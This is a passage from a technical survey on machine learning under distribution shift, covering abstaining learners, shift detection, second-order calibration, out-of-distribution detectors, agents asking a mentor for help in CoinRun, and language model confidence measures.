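SelectiveNet handled the capital letters well, so a selector does not always need the test batch when the shift is natural. It failed on the adversarial test, as the theory predicts for any selector fixed in advance. That test was easy for the new method, though, because 24,000 copies of eight images are easy to distinguish from ordinary handwriting. In general, a single rule for telling training inputs from test inputs is not enough, because a suspicious cluster may lie so close to the training data that no rule in the class separates them. The full algorithm therefore looks for disagreements between rules.

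### An alarm for harmful shift

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turn the idea into an alarm for a classifier already in use. They train new classifiers to agree with it on the training data and disagree with it on a batch of new inputs, then repeat this with batches from the training distribution to see how much disagreement is normal. The alarm goes off if the new classifiers disagree with the original much more often on the new inputs. A second version measures the uncertainty of the old and new classifiers' averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements. Both versions use a threshold that allows 5% false alarms.

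The method also makes the search take less computation. With 20,000 training cases, Rejectron's artificial data set would contain about 400 million copies of those cases. Ginsberg and colleagues instead weight each new input so lightly that all the new inputs together count for less than one training case.

They tested the alarm on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, on tissue slides from other hospitals, and on data from heart patients in other health systems. Each row of the table gives the share of shifted batches that the alarm detected and the share detected by the best of seven other methods in that row.

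| Data | Batch size | Disagreement version | Uncertainty version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| Photographs | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart patients | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart patients | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

Detecting a change of hospital from ten slides is useful to a clinic that cannot wait for thousands of cases. On ten photographs, the difference between the methods is within the margin of error. The alarm also gives no guarantee about individual predictions. Ginsberg and colleagues found that if the new classifiers train for too long, they learn to disagree on nearly everything, including ordinary images, so the researchers stop training early if accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution falls by more than five points.

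### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

A learner that only needs to raise an alarm might be easier to build than one that judges each input. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define such a learner. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the learner either rejects the entire test distribution or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

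- If it accepts, the classifier's error rate on Q is at most ε.
- If Q is the same as P, it accepts.

The second condition is weak because it allows a TDS learner to reject all 20,000 scans in a test set when only 300 show a new disease. A PQ learner could answer most of the 20,000.

Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for when the training data have a convenient shape, such as a bell curve in every direction. One method compares the average of each feature in the training and test data, then the average product of every two features, and so on up to k features at a time. If any averages differ noticeably, the learner rejects the test data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match up to a high enough degree, a good fit on the training data carries over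 to the test data.

Any PQ learner can also serve as a TDS learner by accepting a batch of test cases when its selector rejects few of them. In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, conversely, any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner when nothing is assumed about the training distribution.

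If the TDS learner accepts, nothing more is needed. If it rejects, it has distinguished a batch of test cases from a batch of training cases, and the proof uses this to judge single cases. Suppose the learner accepts 99% of batches of 1,000 training cases but only 49% of batches of 1,000 test cases. If the training cases in a batch are replaced by test cases one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.05 points. With the other 999 cases held fixed, the learner's decision is very weak evidence of whether the remaining case comes from P or Q.

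The proof combines many such signals to sort inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again inside each region. It ends with three kinds of region:

- Where the TDS learner accepts, the new learner uses its classifier.
- Where nearly all the cases come from Q, the new learner rejects.
- Where nearly all the cases come from P, it can answer anything, because few test cases fall there.

The construction is efficient only in theory. The number of sorting steps grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch of 1,000 requires millions of steps for each input.

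### Why halfspaces are hard

The equivalence has an unfavorable consequence for halfspaces, which are among the simplest rules in machine learning. A halfspace multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. With two features, its boundary is a straight line.

Learning a halfspace is easy when the test data come from the training distribution, since any halfspace that fits a large enough training set will do. Rejectron's search is harder because it must find the halfspace with the fewest errors on an artificial data set, even when no halfspace fits that set perfectly. This problem is NP-hard in general. Before 2026, it seemed possible that a different algorithm, such as a TDS learner, could avoid this search.

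Klivans and colleagues combine their result with earlier work on PQ learning to show that this is unlikely. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces, with error ε and no assumption about P, would give an efficient way to learn rules that answer "yes" only when about 1/ε halfspaces all do. When their paper appeared, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for learning such a rule with even two halfspaces. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no such algorithm exists when the number of halfspaces grows with the number of features. So even an alarm for the whole batch probably takes too long to compute in the worst case, although the data contain enough information for it.

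### Asking questions before the test

The difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for the true answer at any point it chooses before it sees the test cases. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues works roughly like this:

1. Ask about many random points spread evenly in all directions, and average them, counting each "no" point with a minus sign. The average points almost exactly at right angles to the boundary.
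2. Answer only for inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining error in the estimate cannot matter. With two features, if the estimate is off by at most 2 degrees, every input more than 2 degrees from the estimated boundary is safe.
3. Stretch the space so that a reasonable share of the leftover training inputs moves away from the boundary, and repeat until at most a small share remains.

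With high probability, this learner is correct on every possible input it doesn't reject, and it rejects few cases from P. It doesn't need the unlabelled test batch, because it gives no wrong answers that an adversary could repeat. It therefore meets Rivest and Sloan's standard of reliable learning, apart from a small chance of failure, and all three parts of the demand for a guarantee on any data.

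The algorithm may query any combination of feature values, however unnatural, so the difficulty moves to whoever must answer the queries. For images, a random combination of pixel values looks like static, which a radiologist cannot diagnose.

### Filtering out the suspicious cases

An assumption about the training distribution can also make the computation feasible. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) uses such an assumption to judge individual inputs. Requiring the training and test averages to match would be too strict for a PQ learner. If the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the test inputs from 0 to 1, their averages differ, but the learner must accept almost all the test inputs because half of P lies in their range.

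Their algorithm therefore looks only for averages that are much larger on the test data than on the training data. It first trains a classifier and groups the inputs by whether the classifier labels them "yes" or "no". It then searches each group for a polynomial with such an average. For example, x² might average 1 in training and 50 in the test batch. Some test inputs must then have values of x that are rare in training, so the algorithm rejects every input beyond a suitable threshold and repeats the search. Each step removes a much larger share of the test distribution than of the training distribution.

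This greatly speeds up PQ learning for some classes, such as rules of the form "fever and cough, or rash and recent travel". For a rule with s such combinations drawn from d yes-or-no features, the running time falls from about d^√s to about d^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponents. But the speedup requires the training features to be independent and equally likely to be yes or no, which is not true of real symptoms.

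The method also works with an imperfect hypothesis class, but the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 0.1% of both training and test cases, and the learner may reject 5% of cases from P. The guarantee then allows errors on 4.1% of the test cases, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The 4.1% is about 40 times the best rule's error rate because the cases on which the rule fails may be much more common in Q.

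### Imitating an expert and stopping in time

A robot makes a series of decisions, and a bad one can lead it into situations that its training never covered. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) adapt Rejectron to this problem in *Learning When to Stop*. Their learner receives an expert's situations and actions from a training environment. It also receives the situations the same expert passes through in a new environment, but not the actions, as in dashcam footage that doesn't record the steering.

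The learner picks one policy that fits all the demonstrations, along with a small set of validators, which are other policies that fit them equally well. It follows the first policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. The coffee robot would stop at the vase if one validator reached straight through it and another went round. The number of validators needed does not depend on how long the task lasts.

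Goel and colleagues prove that both the stopping rate in the training environment and the loss from wrong actions in the new one shrink like √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The loss is a share of the highest possible cost. For a million policies and a 5% chance of failure, their bound requires about two million demonstrations of each kind to bring the stopping rate and the loss below 10%.

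In practice they used 30 labelled demonstrations and made approximations that the theorem does not cover. They tested the method on five simulated tasks and let the expert take over whenever the learner stopped. The middle column below shows what share of the performance gap between the unaided learner and the expert these takeovers closed.

| Task and change | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in training environment |
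|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot, 60% less motor torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The middle column is informative only alongside the last one, because a learner that called the expert at the start of every new episode would close the whole gap. Together, the two columns show that the learner can usually recognise the new environment in time and rarely raises a false alarm in the old one. In every task except the pendulum, a simple vote among the candidate policies worked about as well as the more elaborate choice of validators. Training the validators to disagree on the new situations mattered more for the walking robot, where the method closed only 16% of the gap without it.

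It did badly when the change did not lead to unfamiliar situations. With a milder loss of torque, or with wind, it closed 11–14% of the gap, and after a single shove at the start it closed none. The learner may also stop in nearly every episode in the new environment. Someone also has to film an expert there first, which for the coffee robot means filming a person making coffee around a vase.

### Which assumptions a large neural network meets

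PQ learning assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same. Whether it does depends on the world rather than the model. The assumption holds for handwritten letters, but not for the heart patients in England whose risk changed over time, or for a question such as who is prime minister.

The true rule must also lie in the hypothesis class. A large network nearly meets this condition because it can represent a huge variety of rules. But this flexibility also makes the guarantee vacuous, because a network's VC dimension is typically at least of the order of its number of weights. With a billion weights, guaranteeing an error of 10% would take about 100 billion labelled cases and as many unlabelled ones, even ignoring constants. For almost any new input, some rule will fit all the training data and contradict the network, so an exact version of Rejectron would reject far too much.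 Early stopping prevents this in practice, but then the method's success depends on which rules training tends to find, which the theorem does not cover. Networks generalise much better than their VC dimension suggests, so the method may still work without a useful guarantee.

A smaller class of rules does not solve the problem if it leaves out the true rule. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of cases, no learner can guarantee that errors on Q and rejections on P both stay below 3.5%. The guarantee for their algorithm allows it to err on 30% of cases and reject 57%, however much data it has.

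Many networks receive enough inputs to form batches, but their users want answers immediately. A company that runs a chatbot could collect a day's questions and look for suspicious clusters overnight. This would help with later questions and could reveal which answers needed correction, but it would be too late to stop a robot from breaking a vase. The company would also have to repeat the process with each new batch, because once the selector is fixed, an adversary can start searching for an error that it accepts.

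The last requirement is a search that finds the rule with the fewest errors. Networks can usually fit their training data, but training is not guaranteed to find the network that disagrees most on the test cases. If training misses a disagreement, Rejectron stops too early and accepts answers it should have rejected. Kalai and Kanade note that methods of this kind have proved useful with neural networks, although without theoretical guarantees.

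## Whether a model can estimate its own ignorance

The theorems about abstention are of little use for a large network, because too many rules fit its training data. The network might still have a usable signal of its own ignorance, even if nobody can prove that the signal always works. A single probability can't be that signal, because the network can give 50% both for a fair coin flip and for a settled fact it doesn't know. Checking calibrated forecasts against one answer per question can't distinguish the two cases.

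### Two answers to the same question

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) separate the two cases in *Experts Don't Cheat* by training a model to predict a pair of independent answers to the same question, such as the labels two people give to one photograph.

Suppose a model predicts two answers to the same yes-or-no question and gives each a 50% probability of being "yes". If the answers are tosses of a fair coin, the probability that both are "yes" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the question has a settled answer that the model doesn't know, the two answers always agree, so the model should give "both yes" a probability of 0.5. Subtracting 0.25, the probability for independent answers, leaves 0 for the coin and 0.25 for the unknown fact. For a coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with no hint as to which, the result is between 0 and 0.25.

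| Source of the answers | P(yes) | P(both yes) | P(both yes) − P(yes)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin with a 30% or 70% chance of heads | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Unknown settled fact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column is the variance due to ignorance. For the biased coin, its square root is 0.2, which matches the 20-point difference between the coin's true chance of heads and 50%.

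The subtraction works because a calibrated forecast is an average over a group of inputs that the model treats alike. If p is the true probability of "yes" for one input, two independent answers are both "yes" with probability p². The forecast for one answer is therefore the group's average of p, and the forecast for "both yes" is the group's average of p². Subtracting the square of the first forecast from the second gives the variance of p within the group. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, in each group, its forecasts match the average true probability and its variance estimates match the variance of the true probabilities. They prove that a model calibrated on pairs is also second-order calibrated, and that every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

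The title refers to a student peeking at a neighbour's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't know the answer. After seeing one "yes", the model should keep its forecast for a fair coin at 50% but raise its forecast for a settled fact from 50% to 100%. Johnson and colleagues measure confidence by dividing the probability before peeking by the probability after it, which gives 1 for the coin and 0.5 for the fact. If the model is calibrated on pairs of answers, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on how often, on average, it gives an answer that the true source never would. For the settled fact the limit is 50%, which is exactly how often a guess would be wrong.

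One experiment tested this on a small language model that had learned to make true statements about the digits of π. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, its confidence was 0.53 that the digit is even and 0.09 that it is spelled S-E-V-E-N. Both are close to the chances of a blind guess, 0.5 and 0.1, but its confidence in "six" was higher, at 0.25. Over many digits, the rate of false statements mostly stayed within the limit.

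### What the second answer makes possible

Pairs also remove an obstacle to distribution-free confidence intervals. With one answer per case, a statistician can't tell whether every answer is a coin toss or whether there are a billion cases, each with a fixed answer. Two answers per case would reveal the difference almost at once, because fixed answers always agree and coin tosses agree only half the time.

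More generally, if f is the forecast and y₁ and y₂ are the two answers (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), the product (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f) averages (p − f)², the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability p, which nobody can observe. Johnson and colleagues use these products to build confidence intervals for yes-or-no questions that are valid for any distribution and however badly calibrated the model is. As with other distribution-free methods, the intervals are right for a stated share of cases from the calibration distribution, not for each input.

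They also tested the method on photographs that had each been labelled by more than fifty people. The spread of those labels shows which pictures are ambiguous, so the researchers could compare each model's estimated variance with its squared error. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The figures below are sums over all the classes.

| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
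|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet (one network with random extra inputs) | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its stated variance did not change at all.

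In another experiment, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time, and plain imitation would have led it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. It trained on pairs of expert paths that avoided the same patch, so seeing one path helped it predict the other. That improvement showed that the model lacked information the experts had. With a strict confidence threshold, the model walked around the lake whenever it couldn't see the patch.

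### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires calibration on pairs, which training can produce only for inputs like the training data. In Young's example, every training input is of type 0 and has a coin-flip label, while all inputs of type 1 share one hidden label. Paired training data would therefore consist entirely of independent coin flips, and a model that treated both types alike would estimate its ignorance about type 1 as zero when it is actually total. The confidence measure failed similarly in the π experiment when the model's own first answer was malformed, and so unlike anything in its training data. The measure should never exceed 1, but in these cases it was occasionally 10,000 or more.

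The method also needs a second answer that is independent of the first. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends pair prediction to numerical quantities and proves that using the same answer twice yields only the total uncertainty. If every toss of a fair coin appears twice in the data, the outcome looks like a settled fact because the two copies always agree. Laboratory scientists often repeat measurements independently, and the paper uses measurements from a wind tunnel, but most machine learning data sets have one label per input. Even independent human labels can share a mistake. If everyone who labels the data believes the same myth, the model will learn the myth and correctly report that it can predict people's answers.

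Two answers per question determine only the average and variance of the true probability, p. Suppose one coin's chance of heads is either 30% or 70%, equally likely, and another's is 10% with probability one fifth and 60% with probability four fifths. Both have an average of 50% and a variance of 0.04, so pairs of flips have the same distribution for both coins, but the probability of three heads in a row is 18.5% for the first and 17.3% for the second. Higher-order calibration extends the idea to k answers per question, from which a model can learn the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. Each increase in k describes the model's ignorance more fully and requires another independent answer to every question.

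### Disagreement between networks

Most engineers have only one label per input, so they estimate ignorance by measuring how much models disagree, such as the members of an ensemble. A Bayesian neural network instead assigns probabilities to many possible settings of its weights. Calculating these probabilities exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers approximate them, for example by fitting a bell curve around the trained weights (the Laplace approximation) or by running one network several times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

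For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty in the average forecast splits into two parts:

variance of the outcome = average of q(1 − q) over the members + variance of q between the members,

where q is one member's forecast. If every member gives a coin 50%, the sum is 0.25 + 0. If half the members give a settled fact 0% and the other half 100%, it is 0 + 0.25. These are the numbers that pair prediction produces, but here they come from differences between training runs, not from the world. Nothing forces members to disagree when they are ignorant. Ten networks trained on the Army's tank photographs from different starting weights could easily all learn to sort by brightness, and they would then agree that a Soviet tank under cloud is American.

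Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this flaw makes current estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete. They trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that wiggles rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks failed to learn the wiggles, which Jiménez and colleagues blame on regularization, the part of training that discourages complicated fits. Regularization pushed every network the same way, so their predictions were similar, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low where it was systematically wrong. The ensemble attributed its errors there to noise in the data, although that region had hardly any. Jiménez and colleagues point out that comparing the members can't measure this shared error, a bias, because the comparison doesn't include the true values.

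They conclude that a complete estimate is unattainable. That seems right for data with one label per input. Paired answers weaken the claim, because the average of (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f) reflects every difference between the forecast and the true probability, including bias. But that average covers only familiar inputs, and the shared errors that matter most may be on unfamiliar ones.

### Testing the spread

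If an ensemble's spread is supposed to mean something, it should be possible to test it. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a standard called epistemic calibration. Take all the inputs that receive exactly the same collection of forecasts from the members. If those forecasts average 70%, the event should happen for 70% of these inputs. Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to a condition on the spread, namely that the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency r equals their variance. The equivalence follows from

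average of (r − q)² = variance of q + (r − average of q)²,

whose last term is zero only when the average forecast is right.

This standard is stricter than ordinary calibration, which can hold even when two groups with the same average forecast but different spreads have errors in opposite directions. It implies that the spread of an epistemically calibrated ensemble adds no information about the outcome beyond its average forecast. Hoarau presents this result as an impossibility theorem and considers it complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues: biases rule out an estimate that is correct everywhere, but a model that passes the test can still be trustworthy locally.

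However, the test can't detect the ignorance that pairs reveal. If every member of an ensemble gives "yes" a 50% probability on each of a thousand settled questions, and the answer to half of them is "yes", then the observed frequency is 50% and the spread is zero. The ensemble is perfectly epistemically calibrated, yet its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero for facts it knows nothing about. Hoarau measures error against the frequency in a group of inputs, not against the truth for each one, and a test based on single labels can hardly measure it any other way.

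The test can still show differences between methods. Hoarau split the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten yes-or-no tasks and found that Monte Carlo dropout and a closely related method did well, while random forests (large collections of decision trees) did worst among the methods the test was meant for. Bayesian logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries, was almost perfect on artificial data with a straight boundary but poor on the photographs, so its uncertainty estimates were reliable only when its assumptions held.

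In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test an ensemble against a weaker requirement, that at least one weighted average of its members' forecasts is calibrated. The weights can vary from input to input. If no such average is calibrated, the true probabilities must lie outside the range the ensemble covers. But an ensemble can pass the test and still leave out the true probabilities.

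### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognise strange inputs directly. Each one computes a score for an input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Common scores include:

- the highest probability, or the highest logit, that the classifier gives to any answer, with a low value counting as strange;
- the distance between the input's features (the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits) and the nearest class average, usually the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where familiar inputs vary little;
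- the average distance to the nearest few familiar inputs;
- the disagreement within an ensemble.

In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) describe the usual method, in which developers set the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs score above it. The classifier abstains on inputs above the threshold and answers the rest normally. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also cite 2019 work by Hein and colleagues on a weakness of scores based on logits, which is that the classifier often becomes more certain as inputs move away from the training data.

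The way most networks compute can make them confident far from their data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the leading logits grows forever unless they change at exactly the same rate. With two classes, the confidence is 88% at a gap of 2, 98% at a gap of 4 and 99.995% at a gap of 10. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, since a temperature of 2 only doubles the gap needed to reach the same confidence. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so real photographs can't go infinitely far in any direction. The result is therefore mainly a warning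 that a network doesn't output low confidence by default where it has no data. Scores based on distance from the data don't have this problem.

Some limits apply to every score. Suppose 1% of ordinary lung scans have a faint shadow, and a new disease produces scans that look exactly the same. If most of the shadowed scans in next month's batch come from the new disease, the detector should flag them, and if hardly any do, it should let them through. The training data contain no examples of the disease, so the detector must respond the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved several impossibility theorems for learners that must detect unfamiliar classes without having seen any. They also found conditions under which such a learner can succeed, and argued that some practical settings meet them.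 Detection can therefore work, but developers have to rule out some kinds of unfamiliar data in advance, much as an abstaining learner has to exclude most rules.

### Asking for help in CoinRun and Maze

When the coin in the game CoinRun is moved, a trained agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, because the coin was always at that wall in training. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training in CoinRun and in a second game, Maze, does not fully specify the true goal, so the agent can learn that goal only if the learning algorithm happens to favour it. An agent that noticed the coin was in an unusual place could ask for help.

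Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave the agent an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. At each step the agent could take its own action or ask for the expert's. They tested several rules for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels, at equal rates of asking. All five rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and found no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin.

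Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, on the raw images and on the agent's internal representation of them. The version that used the internal representation did better than the action-based rules, but only about as well as asking the expert at random moments. Asking at random clearly beat all five action-based rules, probably because it brought in the expert before the agent had gone wrong.

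To see how much better a rule could do, they trained two more on the test levels, which no real developer could do. Both did far better than everything else. The one that saw the images asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and on none when it wasn't. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. The agent's representation apparently did not include the coin. Nothing in training had required the network to represent it, and a detector that relies on the network's features can't detect that something has moved if those features leave it out.

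In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. One of the two best rules in CoinRun asks with a fixed small probability at every step. If that probability is 1%, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked, while an agent still going after 500 steps has almost certainly asked. The rule is in effect a timer, and it beat the more sophisticated detectors across the CoinRun and Maze tests. In CoinRun, neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD did better than handing over randomly chosen levels at the start.

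Under the other good rule, the agent asks for help when its highest action probability is low. This seems to contradict the earlier study, where rules of this kind did worse than asking at random. The change in the set-up may explain the difference, because a single request at the wall is now enough for the expert to go back and fetch the coin.

Plaut says all these methods are moderately successful at best, and explains that the timer works only because standing at the wrong wall does no harm. The coffee robot can't rely on a timer, since it might break the vase in the first second. The agents tested are also small and the games simple, so the results don't show that a network with richer features would miss the coin.

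### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is general. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from familiar ones, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and they think no adjustment to the score can fix this.

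In one study, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them nearly the same features. The study also tested 14 larger networks on ImageNet with logit-based scores. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They also gave ordinary ImageNet pictures that showed several objects scores that suggested the pictures were unfamiliar.

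The usual remedies helped less than one might hope:

- **Choosing better features.** Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.
- **Adding a class for "anything else".** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
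- **Training the network to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most tests, but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- **Using a much larger network.** Even the largest one tested, trained on images from across the internet, gave some familiar and unfamiliar pictures features that no simple classifier could separate.

A system could model its inputs and flag improbable ones as unfamiliar, but a more accurate model doesn't always detect them better. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability, though an input of 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. It ranks a random unfamiliar input as less probable than a random familiar one about 86% of the time.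 A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of 0, would rank larger numbers as less probable and reach 92%, the best possible rate. Detection depends on how the two distributions compare, which can't be determined from the familiar one alone.

Their argument that unlimited familiar data would eliminate a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty about its weights, and so its epistemic uncertainty, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist, goes too far. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer did get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. But epistemic uncertainty vanishes only if familiar data can determine every weight that matters. In Young's example, a Bayesian with a separate variable for the hidden label stays completely unsure about inputs of type 1 after a million cases of type 0. The failure occurs because the features or the set of rules left out the relevant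 possibility, as they did with the coin.

Defenders of detection also have a practical reply. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves results, and a detector that catches 40% of strange inputs may be worth having if false alarms do little harm. This is a fair argument for using a detector as one safeguard among several, but it doesn't justify treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that an input is safe.

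### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether the answer is likely to be wrong, which is what users most need to know.

| | Answer probably right | Answer probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A Soviet tank in sunshine | A heart patient like those in the training data, after the risk has changed |
| Unfamiliar input | A load of two crates, for a lift learner that has seen only three carried | A Soviet tank under cloud |

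A detector is meant to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but a user wants to know which answers are correct. One of the language tests by Li and colleagues shows how much this difference can matter. They took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs from a second data set. Logit-based detectors accepted more than 95% of these pairs as familiar, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But the second data set poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so accepting most of the pairs may have been right for a user who wants correct judgements. Li and colleagues recommend that developers decide whether a system should flag a changed input or cope with it, because training for one can harm the other.

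Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz try to express both kinds of uncertainty in one set of probabilities. In their example, a classifier for cows and camels may receive a blurry cow or a screwdriver. The usual method checks only for strangeness, so it may reject an odd picture that is easy to classify. They add a third answer, "something else", relabel the strangest 5% of held-out familiar pictures with it, and fit a curve that converts the strangeness score into a logit for that answer. The classifier then divides probability among all three answers, so it can still label a clear cow in an odd setting as a cow. They report better results than the usual method on a range of ImageNet tests. The method still assumes that the oddest familiar pictures are a good guide to truly foreign ones, and it can't detect unfamiliarity that the strangeness score misses.

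PQ learning's test for disagreement is closer to what users need. It would flag the Soviet tank under cloud but not the two crates, as long as its candidate rules include one about the tank's shape.

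## Whether language models' confidence carries over to new kinds of question

People ask language models about almost anything, so nobody can list in advance which questions will be unfamiliar. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in its answers in several ways, and that confidence is accurate on some kinds of question. Results are more mixed on kinds of question that were not used to calibrate the model.

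### Four ways to read confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. If someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, a researcher can measure its confidence in four main ways:

- Use the token probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, this means the probability of the letter the model picks. For a free answer it is usually an average over the tokens, which mixes doubt about the city with doubt about the wording ("Canberra" or "It's Canberra").
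- Ask the question many times and group the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers name Canberra, the confidence is 70%.
- Ask the model to state a percentage.
- Train a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) and estimates the chance that the answer is right.

Different measures of confidence can differ widely for the same model. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, compared them on Qwen3-8B, a small open model they had trained further on mathematics. The model solved a little over 60% of the problems in five test sets. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, its token probabilities 72% and the agreement among ten samples 74%, while a probe's estimate averaged 64%.

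Ni and colleagues also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence values would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Stated percentages scored 0.72, token probabilities scored 0.84, and agreement and the probe each scored 0.90.

A miscalibrated model can still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, imagine a model whose confidence is 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. This model is miscalibrated, but a threshold of 85% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

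Because every sample comes from the same model, a common myth in the training text can lead all the samples to agree on a wrong answer. Second-order calibration instead uses two real-world answers.

### The first tests

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt set out the options in a suitable format. When the researchers showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was true, the probability the model gave to the token "True" was also a useful guide to whether the answer was correct.

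They then trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". This estimate rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint for solving a maths problem, so the models had learned more than a list of easy topics. On kinds of task not included in this training, P(IK) still partly separated the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Later studies have also often found that the ranking of questions transfers better than the probabilities.

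### Why predicting text can produce calibration

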